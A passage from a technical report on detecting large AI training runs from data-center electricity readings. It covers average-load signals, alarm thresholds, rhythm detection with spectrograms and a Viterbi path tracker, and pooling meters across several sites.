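With new accelerators, the added load is unmistakable if the run uses one site, fairly clear at each site if it is split across five, and no larger than an ordinary fluctuation at each if it is split across twenty. If the accelerators had already been running at 70% on earlier work, with everything else unchanged, the added load would be six standard deviations of ordinary variation at one site, but only 1.2 at each of five.

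Replacing other work can therefore reduce the signal more than spreading the run across sites. If the run is split over n sites and its accelerators already drew a share r of their training power, the added load at each site is 20 × (1 − r) ÷ n standard deviations. Using accelerators that already drew 70% of their training power, instead of new ones, reduces the signal as much as splitting the run over 3.3 sites. At 90%, the reduction equals a split over ten sites, and at 100% there is no signal, even if the whole run is at one site.

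A verifier who learns that a run used five sites still doesn't know whether the run would be detectable in one meter's readings. Purchase records and construction dates show whether the accelerators were new, so they can be as useful here as a list of the participating sites.

Site size also matters. If the standard deviation of ordinary variation is always 2% of a site's load, it would be 6 MW at a 300 MW site, and an added load of 60 MW there would be ten standard deviations. A verifier who can install only one meter should prefer the site where the training run makes up the largest share of the load.

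### Choosing a threshold for an alarm

A verifier has to decide how large a rise is worth investigating. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above the expected load, and the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A single hourly reading then has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the threshold when nothing has happened. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that gives about 12 false alarms per site. A verifier monitoring 50 sites would have roughly 600 a year to investigate. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to about one false alarm per site every three and a half years.

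At the lower threshold, a run that adds four standard deviations has an 84% chance of triggering the alarm in any given hour, so the verifier would almost certainly notice it on the first day. A run that adds 1.2 standard deviations triggers the alarm in 3.6% of hours. That is 27 times the false alarm rate, so the verifier might eventually notice that alarms had become more frequent, but any single alarm would be weak evidence of a run.

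Because a training run lasts for weeks or months, the verifier can also average over a longer time. This works well only if the fluctuations are independent. Suppose the 15 MW of ordinary variation has a fast part of 12 MW that is independent from hour to hour and a slow part of 9 MW that lasts for weeks. (Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and 12² + 9² = 15².) Averaging over 16 hours reduces the fast part to 3 MW but leaves the slow part unchanged, so the combined variation is 9.5 MW. The run's 18 MW load then equals 1.9 standard deviations instead of 1.2. Further averaging cannot raise this above 2, the ratio of the load to the slow part alone.

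These calculations also assume that the verifier knows the expected load exactly. If the verifier must estimate it from a single earlier reading, which also has a standard deviation of 15 MW, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 21 MW. An added load of 60 MW is then 2.8 standard deviations instead of four.

Fluctuations in a site's electricity use are unlikely to follow a bell curve. Power cuts, maintenance and sudden shifts of work between sites cause large changes much more often than the curve predicts. A verifier should set the threshold from the site's own history and expect more false alarms than a bell curve would imply.

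### Sudden starts and stops

A 60 MW rise within a few minutes is more suspicious than the same rise over a morning. User demand normally rises over hours as people wake up and go to work, although a major event can cause a faster surge. A large synchronous run can switch thousands of accelerators from one state to another together, and *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes how this can produce a single step in load at the grid connection. Meier and colleagues also warn grid operators that AI training can start and stop with little notice.

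A run's stop may be easier to detect than its start. When a run replaces other work, its start changes the load only by the difference in power between the two workloads. If the run fails, its accelerators sit idle until other work is assigned to them. In the five-site case, the accelerators at each site draw 60 MW in training and perhaps 12–15 MW when idle. The run's start adds only 18 MW, but a sudden stop removes 45–48 MW, or about three standard deviations.

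To detect such an interruption, the verifier needs a short averaging time. A ten-minute interruption lowers an hourly average by only about 8 MW, but it lowers a 15-minute average by about 30 MW if it falls entirely within that period. The verifier should then compare the drop with the ordinary variation in 15-minute averages, which is probably larger than in hourly ones. Meta's tests with about 98,000 GPUs suggest that interruptions of a few minutes are common in very large synchronous runs, so the verifier may have many chances to detect one.

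The drop may also be smaller than this. To prevent rapid power swings, Meta developed software that fills short gaps in training with dummy calculations. Ardestani and colleagues report that these calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. If similar software keeps running during an interruption, the load will fall much less than it would if the GPUs were idle.

A run can also start just as another job ends. If the run draws 60 MW and the other job, elsewhere on the campus, was drawing 50 MW, a single meter at the grid connection registers a rise of only 10 MW. This needn't be an attempt to hide the run, because an operator with expensive accelerators has good reason to start the next job as soon as the last one ends. Separate meters for each building would show both changes if the jobs ran in different buildings.

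Grid disturbances cause large false alarms. When the voltage dips, a data center may protect its computers by switching to batteries or generators, and its grid meter registers a sudden fall. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a fault in northern Virginia in July 2024 that led data centers to take about 1,500 MW off the grid for hours. In July 2026, another fault in the same eastern grid region, PJM, caused about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power. Sites have taken from less than a minute to several hours to return to the grid, and the resulting rise in load could look like the start of a training run.

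The size of such a fall is hard to predict. One Virginia site dropped about 20% of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds, but dropped all of it on another occasion, when the voltage fell only to 75% for 75 milliseconds. Cheerla and Yogarathnam add that, in a simple electrical model, a reduction in computing and a switch to backup power can produce identical readings at the grid connection. A verifier should therefore check sudden changes against the utility's fault records before attributing them to training. A meter on the backup generators would also help, though it wouldn't register power from batteries.

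### Growing sites and unreliable baselines

This comparison depends on knowing what the site would have drawn without the training run. Last year's readings are a good start for an old, stable data center, but many AI campuses have no such history. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, found that utilities had little past data on these customers, rarely shared it with each other, and often considered the customers' own forecasts unreliable. They also warn that new kinds of AI training may produce daily load patterns that even the data center's owner did not expect.

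The best measurements of load growth come from Texas. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues analyzed meter data from 54 sites there, including 28 large cloud data centers, six large AI data centers and 13 cryptocurrency mines. Load typically climbed for one to two years after a site began operating. Even then, the highest peaks averaged only 40–50% of the power the site was permitted to draw. Ordinary daily peaks averaged about 20% of that limit for nearly three years and reached 30% only after more than five. The size of a site's grid connection is therefore a very poor estimate of its normal load.

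The date when a site began computing was just as uncertain. Half of the cloud sites began within 88 days of first drawing power, but a tenth took more than 1,042 days. A verifier who knows when a utility connected a new site still cannot predict when its load will begin to rise, so a sudden increase two years later may just mean that the site opened late.

Large campuses grow in blocks. At Meta's 150 MW site, each data hall has three main switchboards of about 3 MW, so filling one hall can add as much as 9 MW. A whole building adds about 30 MW, which is two standard deviations in the 300 MW example. Two buildings opening together would add about 60 MW, as much as the training run adds at each site when it is split across five sites with new accelerators.

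Data centers are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Different sites have held that record over time, but a single campus can grow just as quickly while its owner is filling it. An 800 MW campus growing at that rate would add about 57 MW in a month, nearly as much as the 60 MW added by the training run.

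A verifier can reduce the problem by comparing shorter periods. The same campus would grow by about 13 MW from one week to the next, which is small compared with a 60 MW run but not with an 18 MW one. The verifier could subtract steady growth, but when growth comes in blocks, a new hall and a new run can look the same in the readings.

Correcting for growth can also remove evidence of a training run. Suppose the verifier uses the average of the previous 30 days as the expected load. If a run adds 60 MW, the full increase shows on the first day. After 15 days, the expected load includes half of the increase, and after 30 days it includes all of it, so the run no longer stands out. The verifier can avoid this by fixing the expected load before the suspected start, but the longer it stays fixed, the more real growth it leaves out.

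A training run that starts in a newly opened building adds the largest possible load, but the opening itself explains the increase. Permits and satellite images can help show when the building was ready. They can't show whether its accelerators are training a model or serving users.

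## Looking for the rhythm of training in one site's power

Average power is of little use for detecting a training run that replaces other work or starts in a new building. A faster meter can help in both cases because it can detect the rhythm of training iterations, which typically last about a second to several seconds each. Cooling, growth and user demand mostly change over minutes to months, so they hardly interfere with this rhythm.

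In the example of a 300 MW run split over five sites, the run replaced other work and so added only 18 MW at each site. But if each of a site's 50,000 accelerators draws about 255 watts less while communicating, as in the simulation described below, the site's load falls and recovers by about 13 MW in every training step, whatever the accelerators were doing before the run.

### Why training has a rhythm and serving does not

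In a synchronous run, all the accelerators compute at the same time and then wait together for one another's results. A GPU can draw close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while exchanging gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) gives power readings from a large training job on H100s. (Lockwood quotes this paper, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, on jobs that span several data centers on one grid.) Most of the fluctuation in this job was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second), so a cycle took between a third of a second and five seconds. In other jobs, a cycle can take tens of seconds.

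The accelerators' power rises and falls together, so the swing in total power grows in proportion to their number. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power while fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 to 64 H100s, and found that the standard deviation of total power grew linearly with the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, eight times as many would have produced only about 2.8 times the variation. The standard deviation also includes the slow start of each job, so it is only indirect evidence about the rhythm.

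The rhythm in the chips' power draw should also be visible at the grid connection. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks on different racks in a synchronous job are only milliseconds apart, too little to blur a one-second cycle. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that server power supplies limit how fast a facility's load can change, but only over about 50 milliseconds.

Serving users produces a different pattern. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how GPUs serving a language model switch rapidly between reading a prompt (high power), generating the answer (lower power) and waiting. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so the steps keep changing. Separate copies of the model also answer different users, so their ups and downs mostly cancel out. Together, 10,000 independent copies fluctuate only 100 times as much as one copy, whereas 10,000 groups of accelerators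 training in sync would fluctuate 10,000 times as much as one group.

### A rhythm measured on the grid

A utility has already observed a rhythm like this in the load of a real data center. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Dominion Energy employees, describes a July 2025 incident on the company's grid. After one transmission line went out of service, the load on another began to swing by 10–15 MW and set off overload alarms. Operators suspected the grid had become unstable.

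The researchers traced the swings to a 100 MW data center using phasor measurement units, grid instruments that take dozens of readings a second. The site's load had been cycling at 0.4 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds, before the outage. The outage only directed more of the swing onto one line. In about a year of earlier readings, the load cycled most often at 0.2 Hz, and at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The frequency kept changing in December 2024 but was steadier in 2025.

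A site that ran one training job after another might well show this pattern. But Mishra and colleagues describe it only as the site's own load cycle and do not establish what the site was computing. Choukse and colleagues knew that their job was training, but they published power readings from the computing hardware, not from a grid meter.

The Dominion case also shows why the meter must be close to the site. The swing spread over so many lines and transformers that the four generators at the nearest power plant showed no noticeable response.

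### Simulating a site with and without a run

The most developed detector for this rhythm comes from Kimpson and colleagues, who tested it on simulated power readings. They took their model of training from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who had built it to study grid stability. The length of step i is:

step time = 1 ÷ (f × gᵢ × (1 + ξᵢ))

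Here f is the run's basic cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The term ξᵢ is a random variation, typically 10%, that changes at every step, and gᵢ drifts slowly around 1. Kimpson and colleagues added this drift because overheated chips and congested links can slow a real run for tens of seconds to hours.

The computing phase takes up 55–80% of each step. An accelerator draws about 850 watts in that phase and about 30% less while communicating, plus a constant 250 watts. The model also adds small random variations to the power in each phase.

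The detector classifies a five-minute recording by the site's main job, which is serving users under the null hypothesis and a training run under the alternative. In both cases, the main job has 90% of the peak computing power. The other 10% goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, so even a site without a main training run has some faint rhythms.

### Following a frequency that moves

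The detector begins by turning the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency as time passes:

1. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuation in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides each strength by the median of that frame and takes the logarithm. The result, L, is high where one frequency stands out from the rest.

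A training run appears in the spectrogram as a bright line that may drift up or down. The detector looks for the best path through the frames, one bin per frame, and scores it:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and the maximum is over all possible paths. A path's score rises when it passes through bright bins and falls by λ = 1 for every bin it moves between frames. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method also used by sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers, finds the best path without trying every path.

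Suppose there are only three frames, and a run's cadence moves from 0.94 to 1.00 Hz after the first. A path that follows this change might pass through bins with L values of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. The move carries a penalty of 1, so the path scores (6.0 − 1) ÷ 3, or 1.67. A path that stays at 0.94 Hz has no penalty, but its L values might be only 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.8.

Random noise also has a best path, but in noise no slowly moving path stays on bright bins for long. In one example where the main job was serving, the best path scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, a score that only 1% of simulated recordings without the main training run exceeded.

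### Detection rates and the meter they require

At that threshold, the detector caught all of the training runs when the cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A benchmark test that used the average spectra of both kinds of site caught every run.

Two standard tests that look for a fixed frequency did much worse. One compares the highest peak in the spectrum with the median. It caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. The other needs an almost perfectly regular cycle. It never caught more than 3% of runs, because even the ordinary variation from step to step made the cycle too irregular. The changing frequencies at the Dominion site suggest that a detector for real data centers must also be able to follow drift.

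A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for a verifier to act on a single recording. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site without a large run would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one, they calculate p, the share of 5,000 simulated windows without training that score at least as high, and convert it to a weight of 1 ÷ (2√p). They multiply the weights and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five such windows in a row, or 25 minutes of readings, are enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, this method raised three false alarms.

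The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With one-second averages, it fell to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle cancels the rise and fall in power. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Ordinary power records are far too slow to show the rhythm of training. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare a site's planned and actual power every 5 to 15 minutes. Even Meta's rack measurements are one-second averages, which its systems log every few seconds. Phasor measurement units are easily fast enough, taking 30 or 60 readings a second. NASPI, a North American group that works on these instruments, describes them as widely deployed for detecting oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz. For some sites, a verifier may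 therefore need only the utility's permission to use readings it already collects.

### Slower steps at the frontier

The simulated training steps are shorter than those of some real frontier runs. The detector searches for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Jeff Dean spoke of steps lasting several seconds, and Meta has reported steps of about 20 seconds. The Dominion site's most common rhythm, 0.2 Hz or one cycle every 5 seconds, would also fall outside the detector's range.

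Longer recordings should fix this. A 16-second frame contains 16 cycles of a one-second rhythm. To contain 16 cycles of a five-second rhythm, each frame would have to last 80 seconds and the whole recording 25 minutes. A 20-second rhythm would need a recording of 100 minutes, which is still very short compared with a training run of several months. It is uncertain how much else in a data center varies at these slower frequencies, such as cooling equipment switching on and off.

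The existing detector might also catch some slower runs. When power rises and falls sharply, the spectrum has extra peaks at multiples of the basic frequency. Mishra and colleagues saw such peaks in the 0.4 Hz rhythm. A 0.2 Hz rhythm could have them at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, which are inside the search band, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs this slow.

### When the run is a small part of the site

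Kimpson and colleagues also reduced the main run's share of the computing power from 90% to 20%, and the detector still raised the alarm every time. This is only limited evidence that the detector could find a run spread over many sites, because the computing power taken from the main run went to the eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. When the main run had 20%, each of those jobs had 10% and its own rhythm, so the detector may sometimes have been following one of them. The result does not show that the detector could find a run using 20% of a site that was otherwise serving users.

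A rough calculation suggests that a detector could pick out a training run from one site's power. If a 300 MW run is spread evenly over twenty 750 MW sites, it draws 15 MW at each, or 2% of the load. By the simulation's figures, the run's power at each site would swing by about 3.2 MW in every step. The rest of the site could be running about 900,000 accelerators that serve users. If each independent copy of a model used eight accelerators, their combined power would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 MW. With 64 accelerators per copy, it would be about 2.6 MW. The run should stand out because training concentrates much of its swing in one or two of the detector's frequency bins, while serving spreads its variation so widely that only about an eighth would fall within any one bin.

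The same run raised each site's average power by only 0.3 standard deviations if it replaced serving. The rhythm is therefore a much more promising signal than average power when each site has only a small share of a run. But the calculation assumes that copies serving users fluctuate independently, and that nothing else at the site has a strong rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

Other training is the most likely exception. Large developers run many experiments, and an experiment that uses 2% of a campus would look much like one site's share of a frontier run. The detector scores how clearly a rhythm stands out, but it doesn't measure the size of the job. A verifier could estimate the size from the swing in megawatts, but would need to know how far each accelerator's power falls while it communicates.

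### What spreading does to the rhythm

Splitting a run across sites makes each site's power swing smaller but should not remove it. In synchronous training, all sites take their steps together, so each has the same rhythm as the whole run. In low-communication training, distant sites don't have to stay in step, but the accelerators within each site still do, so each site should keep a local rhythm. This is inferred from how the method works, and no published measurement appears to have tested it.

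The strength of the local rhythm would depend on how the operator divides the site. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, one site can contain several learners that each run at their own pace. A site with four equal learners might show four rhythms, each a quarter as large as if a single learner used the whole site. In the example with twenty sites, each rhythm would be a swing of only 0.8 MW.

The occasional exchanges between sites could also leave a slower pattern. If a whole site paused for several minutes at a time, as the machines training INTELLECT-1 did, even a meter that records 15-minute averages could detect the pauses. Methods that send the model in fragments should leave a much weaker pattern.

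A site that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning would probably have no steady rhythm in its power use. A rhythm at a site shows only that some synchronous job is running there. To find out whether several sites are training the same model, a verifier has to compare their readings.

### Other loads with a similar rhythm

The detector responds to any steady cycle in its search band. Kimpson and colleagues tried three rules for telling training from other work, each using more features of the power readings than the path score does. They tested the rules on five simulated loads that were not training, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, user requests that arrived in regular waves, and a power controller that switched up and down. All three rules mislabeled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training.

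Some of these cycles occur in practice. A single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, showed a 0.31–0.45 Hz rhythm caused by its own power management. This should matter less at a large site, because thousands of GPUs would not cycle together unless something synchronized them. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model is a more serious problem, since many accelerators may repeat the same work in step. Backup power equipment can oscillate too. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe an oscillation in Dominion's area that lasted two hours and came from a data center's battery backup system. Its frequency was 14.7 Hz, far above the range of training.

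A verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave observatories do with known rhythms from their own instruments. Building the list requires access to the site. The verifier should also set the detector's threshold using readings taken when nobody was training a large model there, but such readings may never be available at a campus that is always running experiments.

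The simulated data is a broader weakness. Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements, but had no facility-scale readings to test it against. Kimpson and colleagues designed the serving part themselves and made it deliberately noisy by treating all the serving at a site as one copy of a model, so real serving may be easier to distinguish from training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open dataset of measured GPU power during fine-tuning and serving, could help check this, but it would not show what a meter registers when tens of thousands of accelerators share a grid connection with cooling and backup equipment.

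Kimpson and colleagues also found that disguising training can make it much harder to detect, but that the most effective methods they tested needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model.

### Smoothing to protect the grid

An operator may remove the rhythm for reasons unrelated to a verifier. Repeated power swings can damage turbines or set off larger oscillations on long transmission lines. In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off such an oscillation with swings of about 200 MW, and Choukse and colleagues warn that the swings from large training jobs could be bigger. Some utilities now limit these swings. Southern Company, for example, allows fluctuations of at most 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

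Meta already fills the gaps between computing phases with dummy calculations, which slow training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that this "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a cluster that covered a whole region. They don't give the size of any remaining swing, and a detector can find a swing too faint to see in a graph. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, filtering out half of the swing lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Filtering out at least 90% near the middle of the search band lowered the rate to 45–63% per window. But if Meta's software leaves no swing above the site's background noise, this kind of detector cannot work there.

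Data center equipment is also starting to smooth power use. Nvidia's GB200 generation includes controls that limit how quickly power can change and keep it above a minimum. Batteries can store energy during the low-power phase and release it during the next high-power one. *Mitigating Rapid AI Data Center Power Fluctuations with Grid-Forming Battery Storage* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a large battery system for this purpose.

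A verifier can work around a battery by placing a second meter between the battery and the accelerators, where the load still fluctuates. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in rhythm with training. Either meter is practical if one large battery serves a whole building, but much less so if every rack has its own. Neither helps against dummy calculations, because the accelerators themselves then draw steady power.

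Dummy calculations make average power more informative. Filling every gap completely would raise the average power of a simulated accelerator in training from about 1,020 to 1,100 watts, so the increase in load when it switches from serving to training would be about a quarter larger.

Spreading a run across sites may also give its operator less reason to smooth the load. The power draw of a 300 MW run at one site would swing by about 64 MW, far above Southern Company's limit. Split over twenty sites, the run would swing by about 3 MW at each, which is within the limit even without smoothing.

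## Adding up readings from several sites

A verifier with a meter at each of a provider's campuses can combine the readings to detect a run that uses too little power at any single campus to be noticed there. This works because the run raises the load at all the participating campuses at once, while the ordinary ups and downs of different campuses partly cancel out.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a run adds S megawatts in total, divided equally among N sites, and each site's ordinary variation has a standard deviation of σ. Measured in standard deviations, the signal at one site is:

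single-site signal = S ÷ (N × σ)

If the verifier adds up the readings of all N sites, the sum contains the full added load, S. The ordinary variation grows more slowly. If the sites vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is √N × σ, so:

pooled signal = S ÷ (√N × σ)

Splitting a run over twenty sites therefore cuts the signal, relative to ordinary variation, by a factor of 20 at each site but only by about 4.5 in the pooled readings. In the earlier example of a 300 MW run on new accelerators, with 15 MW of ordinary variation per site, the run adds 15 MW at each of the twenty sites, or one standard deviation. In the pooled readings, it adds 300 MW against a variation of 67 MW, or about 4.5 standard deviations.

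With an alarm threshold of four standard deviations, the pooled reading would exceed the threshold in about two thirds of hours. It would cause a false alarm about once every three and a half years, the same rate as any single meter. Twenty separate meters would together cause five or six false alarms a year.

Simple addition works badly when some sites are much noisier than others. Suppose a run adds 60 MW at each of two sites, and ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 15 MW at one and 60 MW at the other. The added load is four standard deviations at the quiet site alone, but only 1.9 in the sum. The verifier should therefore give the noisy site less weight. With the best weights, the combined signal is the square root of the sum of the squared single-site signals, which is √(4² + 1²), or 4.1 standard deviations.

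### Variation that sites share

Campuses do not vary independently if the same heat wave raises their cooling load or the same users wake up and start asking questions. Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems*, describe shared weather, software that schedules work across several sites, and electrical disturbances that travel through the grid as causes of correlation. They give the standard deviation of the sum when every pair of sites has the same correlation, ρ:

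σ × √(N × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

A correlation of 0 means two sites vary independently, and 1 means they rise and fall together. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 increases the variation of the twenty-site pool from 67 to 147 MW and reduces the run's signal from 4.5 standard deviations to about 2.

This modest correlation has a large effect because the shared variation doesn't cancel when the readings are added. At each site, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 6.7 MW of shared variation and 13.4 MW of the site's own. Over twenty sites, the shared variation adds up to 134 MW, while the sites' own variation combines to only 60 MW. At this correlation, however many sites are pooled, a signal measured in standard deviations is at most 2.2 times as large in the total as at a single meter.

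| Number of sites | Each site alone | Pooled, independent sites | Pooled, correlation 0.2 | Pooled, correlation 0.2, accelerators already at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

All signals in the table are in standard deviations. The last column assumes that the accelerators were already drawing 70% of their training power before the run began, so pooling does not help much there.

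The correlation of 0.2 is only an example. Chaudhary and colleagues used 0.4 for three simulated data centers of 200–250 MW, but they chose that figure rather than measuring it. With twenty sites, a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the pooled signal to 1.5. A verifier should calculate the correlation from real readings after subtracting the expected effects of temperature, time of day and growth, since only the unexplained variation matters.

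The verifier can also use campuses outside the run for comparison. Suppose the same shared variation affects twenty participating sites and twenty others. Subtracting one group's total from the other's removes the shared variation and leaves 85 MW, so the run stands out by 3.5 standard deviations instead of 2. Similarly, Xu, Pierre and colleagues found in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound for Forced Oscillations under Multi-channel Power Systems Measurements* that correlated noise in two measurements can sometimes make the estimate of a grid oscillation more accurate.

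### Choosing which sites to add

These calculations assume the verifier knows which sites are taking part. If the provider has fifty similar sites and the run uses twenty, adding up the readings from all fifty lowers the signal from 4.5 to 2.8 standard deviations, even when the sites vary independently.

Picking the sites with the highest readings would be worse, because even if no run were taking place, the total of the twenty highest of fifty readings would typically look 4.3 standard deviations too high. The verifier therefore has to choose the group before looking at the power data. For synchronous training, it can use the capacity of the links between campuses and the age and type of their accelerators to help make that choice.

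Examining all of a provider's campuses is still useful. Suppose the 300 MW run replaces 210 MW of work for users, and the provider moves that work to new accelerators elsewhere. Power use at the participating sites rises by only 90 MW, but the total for all campuses rises by the full 300 MW, or somewhat less if the machines that take over the work were previously idling.

### Steps that coincide

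The timing of changes in power draw provides evidence that can be missed by simply adding up the readings. If a failure stops a synchronous run at twenty sites, and the accelerators fall to their idle level, each site's power draw falls by 11–12 MW within seconds. A drop that size is unremarkable at one 750 MW campus, but twenty simultaneous drops would be hard to explain by chance.

Simultaneous drops at several sites might still have another cause, such as a grid fault like the one in Virginia described earlier. A simultaneous drop in Texas and Virginia would be more suspicious than one at two Virginia sites, because Texas has a separate grid.

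Even without a major fault, nearby loads change at the same time more often than independent loads would. Parshall counted steps of at least 5 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 5 kW) on neighboring building meters at Caltech. In one week, 1,773 of them fell within two seconds of each other, compared with 995 expected by chance. Campuses hundreds of kilometers apart should share fewer local causes, but the verifier would have to measure how often their steps coincide when no training run is under way.

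Low-communication training might also make power rise or fall at several sites at the same time if the sites pause to exchange updates. Parshall took a recording from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and added an artificial load that paused and restarted in this way. A detector found 89% of the restarts to within two seconds. The recording also contained 258 ordinary upward steps of the same size per day, so a single step was weak evidence of a restart. Nobody has published power measurements from a real DiLoCo-style run, let alone from several sites at once.

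### One rhythm at several sites

The sites in a synchronous run should share the same iteration rhythm. Two unrelated runs might both have a rhythm of about 1 Hz, but their steps would not keep lengthening and shortening together.

This suggests a test for whether two sites are training the same model. Suppose the length of each step varies randomly by 10%, as in the model of training that Kimpson and colleagues used for their single-meter detector. At one step per second, five minutes of readings cover about 300 steps. The correlation between the step lengths of two unrelated runs would typically be within about 0.06 of zero. It should be close to 1 for two sites in the same synchronous run, provided that the meters can time each step accurately. This test is inferred from how synchronous training works, and nobody appears to have tried it on power readings.

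Adding the readings second by second should also make a faint rhythm easier to detect. In the earlier rough calculation for twenty sites, the run's power at each site swung by 3.2 MW, compared with 0.9–2.6 MW of random variation from serving users. If the swings line up, they total 64 MW, while the random variation grows only to 4–12 MW.

Signals between sites 1,000 km apart take about 10–20 milliseconds, too little to misalign a one-second cycle much. Differences between the meters' clocks could misalign the readings much more. If two clocks differ by half a second, one site's peaks line up with the other's troughs and the swings cancel in the total.

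The grid can have a similar effect on measurements taken far from the sites. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, calculated how power swings from two data centers combine. The oscillations elsewhere in the grid may reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on the sites' locations and timing. A verifier should therefore meter each campus directly instead of relying on one distant instrument.

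### Methods from grid monitoring

Grid engineers already combine readings from many places to find forced oscillations, which are regular swings that a piece of equipment imposes on the grid. In *Detection of forced oscillations in power systems with multichannel methods*, Follum (2015) found that using measurements from widely separated places improved detection and made it faster.

*Forced Oscillation Detection and Analysis with the DISAT Application* (Follum and Tuffner, 2016) describes software that applies two such methods to data from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency. The periodogram method measures how strongly every channel fluctuates at each frequency, then combines the results. It can find very small oscillations with few false alarms, but needs several minutes of data. The spectral-coherence method compares each signal with a delayed copy of itself, which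 a steady oscillation will continue to match. It works on shorter recordings and shows more clearly when an oscillation starts and stops, but misses the smallest ones.

The test combines the results from all the channels, so a weak rhythm at several sites can count for more than it would at one. The periodogram method discards the timing of the peaks, so it should be less sensitive to small clock errors than adding the readings directly. *A Multi-Channel Method for Detecting Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* (2016) adds a threshold that accounts for correlation between the channels and reports better results than with a single channel.

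These methods would need changes before a verifier could apply them to the meters of several campuses. A grid oscillation usually spreads from one source to many instruments, whereas each campus in a training run is a separate source. The rhythm of training also drifts, and fixed-frequency tests did badly on drifting rhythms in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations. One natural solution would be to add the campuses' spectrograms and use the path-tracking detector to look for one moving line, though this too is an inference that no published work has tested.

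False alarms may be a bigger problem than the published methods suggest. Parshall tried the single-channel test from *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* on real recordings without a training job. The test should have raised about 0.1 false alarms in 120 hours at the Berkeley laboratory, but it raised 37 to 110, depending on the settings. The test assumes that background noise stays the same from hour to hour, but the noise changed. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's correction for correlated channels removed at most 20 to 30 of the false alarms. Parshall then set thresholds from each meter's history, which usually worked much better but still failed when the background changed.

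Follum and Tuffner also found that forced oscillations were common, often at several frequencies at once, and that some stopped and restarted within a single day. A rhythm shared by two campuses could therefore come from the grid between them. The verifier should check whether the rhythm appears in the current each campus draws, and whether it is weaker at nearby sites that aren't taking part.

Grid operators have their own reasons to develop these methods. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, ranks AI training, along with electric arc furnaces, among the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations. Spreading a run across sites may not protect the grid, because in simulations by Ko and Zhu, dispersed data centers could make some oscillations stronger.

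### Energy balance and hidden sites

Parshall's study of the American grid combines meter readings for a different purpose, to find undeclared computing. Apart from losses, the power entering a part of the grid must equal the power leaving it. If a substation meter registers more than all the customer meters below it combined, the difference is lost as heat or feeds a load without a meter. Engineers call this comparison an energy balance.

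Parshall tested it on part of Caltech's campus network. The calculation subtracted the readings of the building meters, on-site generation and a constant 77 kW for losses and any steady unmetered load from the power entering through two transformers. The remaining noise was 3.6–5.3 kW. Switching on a cluster of 16 H100s, which draws 26 kW with cooling, would cause a step five to seven times as large as that noise, even during the day. But this would be only 1.1 to 1.3 times the largest ordinary step of the day, so a single step would not be conclusive.

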